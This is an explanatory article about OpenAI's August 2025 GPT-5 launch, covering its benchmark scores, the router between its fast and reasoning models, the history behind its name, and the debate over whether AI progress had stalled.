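# GPT-5's launch in August 2025 and the claim that AI progress had slowed

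## What GPT-5 was and why so much was expected of it

GPT-5 is an artificial intelligence system that OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released on 7 August 2025. It is a large language model, a program that writes text and computer code by predicting what should come next, one small piece at a time. The name covered several such models. In ChatGPT, a fast model answered most questions, a slower model took the hard ones, and a component called the router chose between the two, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025).

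GPT-5 beat OpenAI's earlier models on nearly all the tests that the company published, and it came first in some outside rankings. Yet five days after the launch, Axios's *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had "landed with a thud". Users were sharing its mistakes in simple maths and geography, and long-standing critics of the technology were saying they had been right. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) quoted the developer Simon Willison, who had tried the model early and called it his new favourite, though he also described it as "competent".

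On launch day, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025), an article on the news site Puck, quoted an AI researcher who thought GPT-5 would be better than earlier models but called it a disappointment "relative to what people were expecting". Those expectations had been growing for more than two years, and OpenAI had encouraged many of them.

### How developers build and test such a model

Work on a large language model starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of each passage in a very large collection of text. After each attempt, the training program slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the right piece more likely next time. Pretraining takes a lot of computing hardware. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*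 The effort is usually measured in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a model's final training run.

Everything the developer does to the model afterwards is post-training. Some of it teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Some of it is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution: the model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. For years this was the small part of the job. Most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training until around September 2024, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in the field.)

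Reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A newer kind of post-training gets these models to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Their answers take longer and cost more to produce, but they are right much more often on maths, programming and science problems.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so high that there is little room left to measure improvement. In June 2025 the company Sierra published τ2-bench telecom, a test of customer service work on which no model had scored above 49%. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 96.7%. A successor many times better at the same work could gain at most 3.3 points.

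The research organisation METR instead measures a model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same tasks and works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon has no maximum, unlike a percentage score, but measuring longer time horizons requires writing longer tasks.

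### The releases from GPT-3 to GPT-5

OpenAI's main releases before GPT-5 fall into two series, one with GPT in the name and one, the reasoning models, with the letter o.

| Date | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Text-only model, at first for developers |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Free chatbot, running on a model from the GPT-3.5 series of the same year |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Successor to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
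| May 2024 | GPT-4o | ChatGPT's default model until August 2025 |
| September 2024 | o1 | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | Second reasoning model; general release in April 2025 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Much larger model than GPT-4, without reasoning |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Fast model, reasoning model and router in one |

Much of the trouble with GPT-5 came from its name, because people had come to expect a major advance from each whole-number GPT release. A week after the launch, the newsletter Understanding AI wrote that GPT-2 was the first language model to write coherent paragraphs on a wide range of topics, that GPT-3 was the first that people could steer to many tasks by prompting alone, and that GPT-4 was so much better than GPT-3 that competitors needed a year to catch up.

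Users could easily see the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The 2020 version of GPT-3 accepted only text and could handle at most about 1,500 words at a time, including its own answer. It continued whatever text it received, so a user had to write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with the answer. With GPT-4, users could ask in ordinary words. Before the end of 2023, they could also give it a photograph or chart and ask questions about it, and the largest version could take in about 25,000 words, roughly the length of a fifty-page report.

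Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number GPT generation, or about 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. People who followed the field therefore expected GPT-5 to bring another hundredfold increase and another improvement that anyone could notice. But OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

### Orion, GPT-4.5 and the name GPT-5

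Epoch AI notes that many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI was working on a model code-named Orion, which the public learned about mostly through anonymous employees.

In October 2024 the news site The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to release Orion by December. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the story as fantasy, and a spokesperson confirmed that Orion would not come out that year. According to The Decoder (2024), which covered the exchange, people inside the company discussed Orion as the successor to GPT-4 but had not decided whether to call it GPT-5.

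The following month The Information, a technology news site, cited sources who called Orion's gain over GPT-4 "far smaller" than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. According to Digital Trends' summary of the report, Orion was clearly stronger at general language work such as summaries and emails, but not reliably better than GPT-4 at coding. The report attributed this to a shortage of good text to train on. The Decoder added that OpenAI had set up a team under Nick Ryder to deal with the shortage, and had trained Orion partly on text generated by GPT-4 and o1. One employee saw a risk that this might make the new model resemble the old ones. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a digest of that autumn's reports, also described disappointing results at Google, where employees had seen slower improvement than they expected despite more data and processing power.

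On 20 December, the Wall Street Journal's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) treated Orion and GPT-5 as the same project and put the cost of a training run at about half a billion dollars. By then OpenAI had done at least two large runs, each lasting months, and each time new problems appeared and the results fell short of the researchers' hopes. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had expected to see the model by mid-2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*.

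OpenAI previewed o3 the same day. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize to test abstract reasoning in AI, called o3's result on his benchmark "a surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). With bad news about the GPT series and very good news about the o-series, anyone trying to judge the pace of progress could find support for either pessimism or optimism.

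OpenAI's next steps fit the press reports about Orion, though those reports relied on anonymous sources, who sometimes have grievances. On 12 February 2025 Altman published a plan, preserved in Willison (2025), to release Orion as GPT-4.5, the company's last model without a chain of thought. OpenAI would then merge the GPT series and the o-series, and GPT-5 would be "a system that integrates a lot of our technology, including o3". In the same post Altman complained that ChatGPT's menu of models had grown too complicated, and promised "magic unified intelligence" in its place. He said GPT-4.5 was weeks away and GPT-5 months away.

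GPT-4.5 followed later that month. Altman introduced it as a "giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks". By then, Fortune (2025) was already writing that OpenAI's approach of scaling up pretraining was nearing its limits.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was likely an attempt at GPT-5. The newsletter Understanding AI agrees that it was the model everyone had been waiting for, and says OpenAI gave it a lower number because it performed so disappointingly. The newsletter also suggests that OpenAI should probably have given the name GPT-5 to o1, which did deliver a dramatic improvement. By early 2025, OpenAI had no single model with both the bigger training run and the leap in ability that a new whole number used to promise. GPT-4.5 had only the bigger training run. OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and got the improvement from post-training and from letting the model work for longer.

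Altman's February plan dealt with this by changing what the name referred to. GPT-5 would now be a simplification of ChatGPT as much as a new model. That was clear to anyone who read the post closely, but probably few of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users did, and for the rest the number still meant what it had meant in 2023.

The plan lasted less than two months. On 4 April Altman announced that o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, would come out separately after all and that GPT-5 would take "a few months" more. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* (2025) quotes his reasons. OpenAI needed enough computing capacity for the demand it expected, and joining the parts smoothly had proved harder than the company thought. The reason Altman called the most exciting was that OpenAI could make GPT-5 "much better than we originally thought". A delay explained that way raises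 hopes further. The change also meant that paying customers got o3, the strongest known ingredient of the planned GPT-5, nearly four months before GPT-5.

### Altman's statements before the launch

In July 2025 Altman said on the comedian Theo Von's podcast that he had felt "useless" when GPT-5 solved a problem he couldn't. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is now a member of the Forbes billionaires* reported the remark as part of a "personal crisis of relevance". Altman also compared the work to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and, according to Windows Central, spoke of moments when scientists look at their creation and ask, "What have we done?"

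At about the same time, The Information gave a much more modest account of the model. It reported that OpenAI's internal tests showed progress in programming, maths and following complicated instructions, but that the improvement over GPT-4 was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The Decoder relayed this before the launch. Its readers had seen a similar report nine months earlier about Orion, by most accounts a different model.

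On Wednesday 6 August, the day before the release, Altman briefed journalists. He said that GPT-5, like the first iPhone with a Retina display (Apple's high-resolution screen), was something he would never want to go back from. That evening he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying battle station from the Star Wars films. *GPT-5 failed the hype test* (Field, 2025), an article for The Verge, reports that one user of the social network X wrote that night that it felt like Christmas Eve.

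At the same briefing, Altman said that talking to GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student, and GPT-4 like a college student. BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reported that he called GPT-5 the first to feel like "a PhD-level expert", which became the line people remembered. On the launch livestream he went further and said the expertise covered "any area you need", as quoted by Pique Newsmagazine.

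This comparison was risky for two reasons. It implied that each new model improved on the last by the same amount, so GPT-5 ought to feel as large a step as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and OpenAI's own staff had reportedly been saying that it was not. The comparison also covered "any topic", while the tests behind it were mostly in maths, science, programming and medicine. A single wrong answer about geography was enough to make the claim look silly, and such answers were not hard to find.

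Altman hedged, telling reporters that GPT-5 was not artificial general intelligence, or AGI (Albergotti, 2025, *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models*). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Altman called GPT-5 only a "significant step" towards it. He also said that scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve with more data and computing power, "absolutely" still held (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*). Some of this was surely salesmanship, since OpenAI was raising very large sums for chips and data centres. The BBC's correspondent Marc Cieslak, who had used the model before the launch, found it "more like an evolution than revolution".

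### The scores OpenAI published

OpenAI described GPT-5 as a "significant leap in intelligence" over all its previous models. The table compares it with o3, which had been the company's best widely available reasoning model, using figures from OpenAI's post for developers.

| Benchmark | What it asks of a model | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Solve problems from an American mathematics contest for strong high school students | 88.9% | 94.6% |
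| FrontierMath | Solve very hard problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the test | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer specialists' questions from many academic fields | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a real software project and a report of a fault in it, then write the fix | 69.1% | 74.9% |
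| Aider polyglot | Solve programming exercises and hand in the solution as edits to a file | 79.6% | 88.0% |
| τ2-bench telecom | Resolve a phone customer's problem with software tools while the customer also acts | 58.2% | 96.7% |
| τ2-bench airline | Do similar service work for an airline's passengers | 64.8% | 62.6% |

GPT-5 is ahead in every row except the last, but the gains are very uneven. Its 94.6% on AIME is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because the small o4-mini had already reached 92.7% in OpenAI's runs, leaving little room to improve. FrontierMath is a better measure of progress, since GPT-5 still failed nearly three quarters of the problems, and the score there rose by two thirds. The largest gain was on the telecom test, but oddly there was no similar gain on the airline version. OpenAI may have fixed one particular weakness, in handling customers who change things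 themselves, without improving tool use in general.

OpenAI obtained these scores with every model at its high setting for reasoning effort, which it called the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. The scores therefore don't apply to the fast model, which answered some users' questions. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because their reference solutions did not run reliably on its machines. This hardly affects the comparison with o3, but it matters for comparisons with other companies' models, because GPT-5 would have scored about 71% if it had failed all 23. OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly, and reported that the same prompt had no effect on o3's performance.

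OpenAI promoted GPT-5's reliability as much as its problem-solving. In tests with web search on, using anonymised questions typical of real ChatGPT use, GPT-5's reasoning model was about 80% less likely than o3 to give an answer containing a factual error, and its fast model was about 45% less likely than GPT-4o. OpenAI also removed the images from a benchmark about charts and asked the questions anyway. The o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

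The improvement in accuracy is real, but it looks larger when measured against o3, a reasoning model that was unusually prone to making things up. On FActScore, which checks each statement a model makes when writing freely about a subject, OpenAI's table gives the share of false statements as 23.5% for o3, 2.8% for GPT-5 and 6.7% for GPT-4.1, a model without reasoning from April 2025. GPT-4.1 made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5 on both parts of LongFact, a similar test. Much of the progress on errors that OpenAI reported came from correcting o3's tendency to make things up. For people who relied on o3 every day, this was perhaps the most useful thing about the release, though it did not make for an exciting demonstration.

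The most direct comparison with human experts that OpenAI reported was an internal test of knowledge work from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and engineering. OpenAI said GPT-5 with reasoning did as well as or better than the experts in roughly half the cases. The company did not release the tasks with the announcement, so outsiders could not immediately repeat the test.

OpenAI's tables covered only its own models, so others had to compare GPT-5 with its rivals, and it mostly did well. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that it ranked first on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten benchmarks, ahead of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and o3.

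The best-known exception was ARC-AGI-2. Each problem on this benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the model must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles need no schooling, only what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls core knowledge, basic notions that children everywhere acquire, typically before the age of four. The rules in this second edition are more complex and harder to generalise than those in the first. GPT-5 scored 9.9%, an awkward result for a system presented as having PhD-level expertise in any subject. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported that Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier, scored about 16% but cost $2 to $4 a task, compared with 73 cents for GPT-5.

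Grok 4 was also narrowly ahead on the easier first edition, with about 68% to GPT-5's 65.7%. Eight months earlier, the preview version of OpenAI's o3 that so impressed Chollet had scored 75.7% on that edition, ten points more than GPT-5. But OpenAI had trained that version on the benchmark's public practice puzzles, and it ran under a compute limit of $10,000, while GPT-5 cost 51 cents a task.

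## The view that AI progress had stalled

In the ten days after the launch, several prominent writers saw GPT-5 as a disappointment and as support for the plateau claim, which holds that large language models had stopped improving much or soon would. Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, raised the possibility on 11 August. A day later the New Yorker published "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" by Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. New Scientist ran the headline "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". In the Financial Times, Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) reported in *Is AI hitting a wall?* that people in Silicon Valley were suddenly asking whether this was as good as AI would get.

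Journalists often turned to Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. In February 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) had already argued that "pure scaling", the strategy of improving models just by making them bigger, had failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment. On launch day, his *GPT-5 hot take* acknowledged that GPT-5 showed good progress on many fronts, but called it "part of the pack". Two days later he published a longer and angrier essay, which readers opened more than 163,000 times.

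### From bigger models to post-training

Newport gave the most complete account of how progress could have stalled, first in the New Yorker and then at greater length on his podcast. His account in *AI CEOs Keep Talking… But Should We Believe Them?* starts in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happened to a language model as they made it larger, gave it more text and trained it for longer. Many specialists expected an oversized model to memorise its training text and do badly on anything new. Kaplan's team found that performance kept improving along a predictable curve, known as the scaling law. OpenAI then built GPT-3, about ten times as large as any language model of the time, and it performed as well as the curve predicted. Newport says GPT-4 did too.

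Those improvements were obvious without charts, since GPT-4 could write working code and GPT-3 could not. Newport played a recording of a Microsoft researcher who had tried GPT-4 early and told an audience at MIT that this was "not 10% increase on this benchmark" but something else. By contrast, Newport counted 26 bar charts and line graphs on OpenAI's announcement page for GPT-5. In a clip on the same podcast, Marcus recalled that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had given talks showing GPT-5 as a humpback whale and GPT-4 as a smaller creature. Marcus said GPT-5 was not as large an advance as Scott had suggested.

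Newport mistakenly describes the scaling curve as getting steeper. Each tenfold increase in training compute lowers a model's error in predicting text by roughly the same small percentage, so each further gain takes about ten times as much compute as the one before. The curve also doesn't show which new abilities a lower error will bring, so a larger model could match the curve exactly and still disappoint its users.

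Newport dates the first disappointments to 2024. Besides Orion, the OpenAI model that became GPT-4.5, he cites Behemoth, a very large model that Meta put off releasing because it was not much better than the company's existing ones. Musk's xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the model was about as good as its competitors. In the autumn of 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, said that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that everyone was now "looking for the next thing".

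The Financial Times explained the trouble by saying that developers had already used up the free text on the internet and were making deals with publishers for more, while chips and energy limited how much they could train. It also cited estimates that OpenAI had used hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's newer chips for GPT-5. Those estimates fit poorly with Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

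The strongest evidence for this view is that three companies ran into similar trouble, and none of them had any reason to exaggerate it. But Newport's sources thought Grok 3 had used only five to ten times the computing resources of GPT-4, far short of the hundredfold increase that used to separate OpenAI's whole-number generations. If they were right, the scaling law predicts a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

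Newport argues that the companies then needed another way to keep improving their models and turned to post-training. He uses the term broadly, to include letting a model work longer on hard questions, or asking it the same question many times and taking the most common answer. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* repeats the comparison from his New Yorker article, in which pretraining produces a car and post-training "soups it up". In this comparison, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, and after that the engineers became mechanics. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Marcus says he wishes he had written the New Yorker article's line that no amount of tweaking will turn a Camry into a Ferrari.

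He thinks the new gains were narrower because this training needs checkable answers, which are plentiful in programming and some kinds of maths but not in most other work. Developers can also aim the training at whatever the benchmarks measure, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say that 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models.

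The car comparison assumes that post-training, like a mechanic's work on a car, can only achieve so much, which is the point in dispute. Nobody knew in August 2025 where the limits of post-training were, because most developers had put little compute into it until autumn 2024. Programming, which Newport expected AI to change dramatically, is also a large exception.

GPT-5's design led Rovatsos to a similar suspicion. His article *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?*, republished by the University of Edinburgh, treats the router as the main technical innovation. OpenAI had not said that the new reasoning model relied on new algorithms or data, so Rovatsos speculated that it might only query existing models repeatedly until they gave better results. Other software companies already made money from such methods, by prompting a model several times or combining several models. If OpenAI was now building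 them into its main product, he thought, this "may well be an admission" that language models could not improve much further towards AGI.

A plainer explanation for the router is Altman's February promise to simplify ChatGPT's menu, since a company can want a simpler menu whether or not its models are still improving. Rovatsos did hedge nearly every step of his argument. He also saw a possible benefit, because engineers might find it easier to control a system that assigns work to specialised parts than one large model that nobody understands.

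### The mistakes that remained

Marcus put more weight on errors than on the history of training. A couple of weeks before the launch, he listed seven faults and limits that he expected in the new model in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*. As a joke, he had copied almost every word from an essay about GPT-4 that he published on Christmas Day 2022, and changed the model number. His point was that if the same list fitted two generations of model, more money and computing power were not fixing the faults.

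After the launch, Marcus reported in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* that the faults remained. Mathieu Acher, whom he relies on for chess tests, confirmed that GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules. A professor at Tufts University sent Marcus a conversation in which the model went wrong on a simple chess problem. It also did badly at pictures with labelled parts, a task Marcus thought anybody working in a bike shop could do better. It still invented facts and sometimes still made mistakes in counting and basic maths.

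Marcus blames all this on distribution shift: a model does well on problems like those in its training data but badly on others. He says he demonstrated this weakness in the neural networks of 1998. A new paper from Arizona State University, like an earlier one from Apple, persuaded him that reasoning models have it too. He thinks this is why so many attempts by several companies to build a "GPT-5 level" model fell short.

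He also defined "hitting a wall" more precisely than the headline writers did, as "real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." By that definition, a model could keep improving at maths and programming for years and still have hit a wall if it sometimes made illegal chess moves.

The examples prove that GPT-5 still made such errors, but they can't show how often, and an error can become much rarer without disappearing. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 made far fewer factual errors than o3, though it improved less on some older models. The pictures are doubtful evidence too, because some people replied that GPT-5 still used an older model to draw them. Marcus thought this a poor excuse for a product that was supposed to be "fully multimodal", meaning able to handle images and other media as well as text. That is a fair complaint about the marketing, but it doesn't help anyone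 judge the new language model. Marcus also wrote that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model". In about an hour of use, it answered several of his first questions correctly and failed badly only when he tried images.

### Slower progress, a ceiling, and the limits of scaling

People arguing about GPT-5 in August 2025 often conflated three claims: that AI progress had slowed, that language models were near the limit of what they could do, and that scaling alone could not reach AGI. Any of these could be true without the others.

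The Effective Altruism Forum post *Notes and updates on GPT-5* accepts that GPT-5 was not a big step up from GPT-4, but denies that this means AI progress had stalled.

Alex Wilkins, a reporter for New Scientist, claimed that progress had slowed. He wrote that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4, but that on many benchmarks the gain was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When the newsletter Obsolete asked him which benchmarks he meant, he named two older tests on which little room for improvement remained, according to its article *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. A new release is relevant evidence about the speed of progress, but how much it shows depends on which earlier model it is compared with, and one company's product can't establish the pace of a whole industry.

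Newport made the claim about a ceiling most plainly when he said on his podcast that today's AI "may be as good as it's going to get, at least for a while". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, told the Financial Times that language models trained purely on text were entering a phase of diminishing returns, but he saw no ceiling for systems that learn about the physical world from video. A reader of Newport's blog made the same distinction, calling the title "extremely misleading" because AI is a much broader category than language models.

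Earlier claims of a ceiling should have made people cautious about saying that AI progress had stalled. *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, by Joe Wilkins of the news site Futurism, cites Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates as an early holder of that view. Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt in 2023 that the technology had "reached a plateau". OpenAI released its first reasoning model the following year.

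GPT-5 could reveal a ceiling only if it was the most capable model OpenAI could build, and Altman said it was not. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes his explanation in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*. Altman said OpenAI could have made "another giant model", but with too few chips it would have disappointed the many people who wanted to use it, so it tried to make GPT-5 cheap to run. Altman had an obvious interest in saying this, but Newport's better evidence for a ceiling is still the trouble with Orion, Behemoth and Grok 3, all of which came before GPT-5.

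The Financial Times article also cites Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton University, who pointed out that OpenAI and others had begun placing their own engineers inside client companies to help them use the models. He said they wouldn't do that if they thought they were close to automating all human work. In his team's tests, GPT-5 had ranked in the middle of the field on tasks from scientific research to customer service, though it was cheap and fast. Mowshowitz saw no conflict between selling products and pursuing AGI, since the sales help pay for the research.

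The same article originally quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, only as saying that it made sense for people to focus on applications. Brundage had added that the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly". After he objected, the newspaper restored the rest of his remark.

Marcus's main claim was that scaling would not lead to AGI, and many researchers shared this view. In a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, most doubted that the current approach would lead to AGI. Joelle Pineau, who had led AI research at Meta and now worked for the start-up Cohere, told the Financial Times that simply adding compute "won't be enough". In the same article, Marcus called GPT-5 the "central icon" of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling and said "it didn't work".

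That is too much to conclude from one product. OpenAI had said before the launch that GPT-5 was not AGI, so its shortcomings disprove only the predictions that it would be. Hardly any product could test the claim properly. By 2025 the leading companies were combining larger models with reinforcement learning and ordinary software tools, so none of their releases relied on scaling alone.

Marcus has since used this point himself. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argues that big AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, which use explicit rules as ordinary programs do. His example is Claude Code, a programming tool from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. If he is right, AI could advance very quickly and he could still be right about scaling.

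Marcus still thought AGI was possible, and not very distant. A few days after his long essay he wrote that it would come, "Maybe in the next decade", and Newport reports that Marcus mentioned the 2030s when they talked. But he expected it to come from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and a lasting internal model of the world. Newport warned his listeners not to take Marcus's views as permission to stop worrying about AI.

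### Altman's remark about chat

Some of Altman's own remarks unexpectedly helped the critics' case. At a dinner with reporters in San Francisco on 14 August, a week after the launch, he said that chatbots like ChatGPT were "not going to get much better", according to the Financial Times. Axios' *Sam Altman: Never mind the launch mess* (2025) gives a fuller version of his remarks. In it, he says that the models have "already saturated the chat use case" and that "The Turing test has passed", referring to the test of whether people can tell a machine from a human in written conversation. But he also said that the models were still improving rapidly. He denied that progress had hit a wall and expected a shorter wait for the next big model than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

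Mowshowitz called the quotation the best point in the Financial Times article, but he thought Altman meant only casual chat. Many everyday questions have something close to a correct answer, and once a chatbot gives it reliably, a more intelligent model can do little except give it faster or more cheaply. Programming and long tasks that a model carries out by itself leave far more room for improvement. The wording in Axios supports this reading, since Altman was talking explicitly about the chat use case. So does his remark around launch day, quoted by Krietzberg, that he saw "orders of magnitude more gains in front of us". However, Altman was planning to spend trillions of dollars on data centres, so he could hardly have said that the models as a whole had stopped improving.

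His remark still supports the critics' case a little. Most people knew AI mainly as a chatbot, so if chat had little room left to improve, they would notice little further progress, whatever happened in programming or science. The remark was also odd because it implied that the chat use case was saturated while the chatbot still made mistakes that a schoolchild could spot, such as its recent mislabelling of a map of the United States.

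### The forecasts

Marcus and Newport both made forecasts that later events could check. The table gives the main ones.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | July 2025 | GPT-5 will still invent facts often, and will reason unreliably in longer and more complex situations |
| Marcus | July 2025 | People who build assistants and agents on GPT-5 will find that it can't reliably work out what users intend |
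| Marcus | July 2025 | GPT-5 by itself will not be able to drive a car reliably, or beat Meta's Cicero program at the board game Diplomacy |
| Marcus | July 2025 | Within a decade, maybe much less, the field will move from pure scaling to combining language models with other techniques |
| Marcus | 9 August 2025 | GPT-5 is unlikely to stay ahead of its competitors for more than a couple of months |
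| Marcus | August 2025 | AGI will come by other methods, perhaps in the 2030s |
| Newport | 12 August 2025 | If the moderate view is right, AI tools will make steady but gradual advances over the next few years, and many people will use them regularly for limited purposes |
| Newport | 12 August 2025 | Programming and academia will change dramatically, and a few occupations, such as voice acting and social media copywriting, might essentially disappear |
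| Newport | 12 August 2025 | AI may not massively disrupt the job market |
| Newport | 25 August 2025 | AI may not get much better than it is now, at least for a while |

Some of these predictions are easier to check than others. Marcus's forecast about GPT-5's lead has a clear deadline, but a prediction that a model will still make foolish mistakes would come true for almost any imperfect system, even one that was improving fast. Newport didn't specify what he meant by "gradual" or "a while" with a figure or a date. On jobs, he was answering Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had warned that AI might wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Newport told listeners that the technology they had was "not giving us 20% unemployment".

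## The view that a faulty launch hid a good model

ChatGPT's router usually sent questions to the fast model, so many people who tried GPT-5 in its first days weren't using the reasoning model behind OpenAI's published scores. The router didn't work at all for part of launch day. Perhaps people were reacting to the way OpenAI released GPT-5, and the reasoning model was about as good as the company had said.

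Altman offered a version of this explanation the day after the launch. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had tested the model early, offered a stronger version, which would hold even if nothing had broken. If they were right, the complaints should have died down once OpenAI fixed the faults, and people who chose the reasoning model by hand should have been satisfied from the start.

### How the router worked

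The name GPT-5 covered more models than most people realised. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document released with them, pairs each one with an older model.

| GPT-5 model | Successor to | Use |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | ChatGPT's fast model, for most questions |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Smaller substitute for the fast model |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | ChatGPT's reasoning model, also available to developers |
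| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Smaller substitute for the reasoning model, also available to developers |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | Smallest and fastest reasoning model, for developers only |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro | The reasoning model with extra computing power for each answer |

The router sent each prompt to either gpt-5-main or gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI said the choice depended on the type of conversation, the complexity of the prompt, whether the answer needed tools such as web search, and whether the user had asked for more thought. Paying users could make sure they got the reasoning model by writing something like "think hard about this" or by picking GPT-5 Thinking from a menu. Once users reached their message limit, a mini version answered their prompts until the limit reset.

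Subscribers to the more expensive plans could also select GPT-5 Pro, which ran the reasoning model along several lines of work in parallel. In OpenAI's comparison of the two on more than 1,000 practical prompts, outside experts preferred Pro's answer 67.8% of the time.

OpenAI kept training the router after the release, using signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. If a user got a fast answer and then asked for the reasoning model, the router had probably chosen wrong. These signals can conflict. People may prefer a quick answer that is slightly worse, and many can't check a hard one, so a router trained mostly on preferences could send too many questions to the fast model. The launch post gave no figure for how often the router chose well.

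OpenAI presented the router as temporary and planned to merge the models "in the near future". But in messages during the livestream, Altman described GPT-5 as already integrated, with "no more model switcher" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-5s Are Alive*). OpenAI still used a switcher, but it was now automatic. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model trained from scratch.

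### What broke on launch day

On 8 August Altman posted a list of updates, which Willison (2025) reproduced in full. Altman wrote that the router, which OpenAI also called the autoswitcher, had broken the day before and been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Axios explained that some prompts had not reached the reasoning model. Altman didn't say how many prompts this affected or exactly how long the fault lasted.

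Altman said GPT-5 would seem smarter from that day. OpenAI was also changing the router's "decision boundary", the point at which a prompt counts as hard enough for the reasoning model, so that users would get the right model more often. This suggests that the router had been making poor choices even when it was working. He promised to show users which model was answering and to make it easier to turn on reasoning by hand. Traffic from developers had about doubled in 24 hours.

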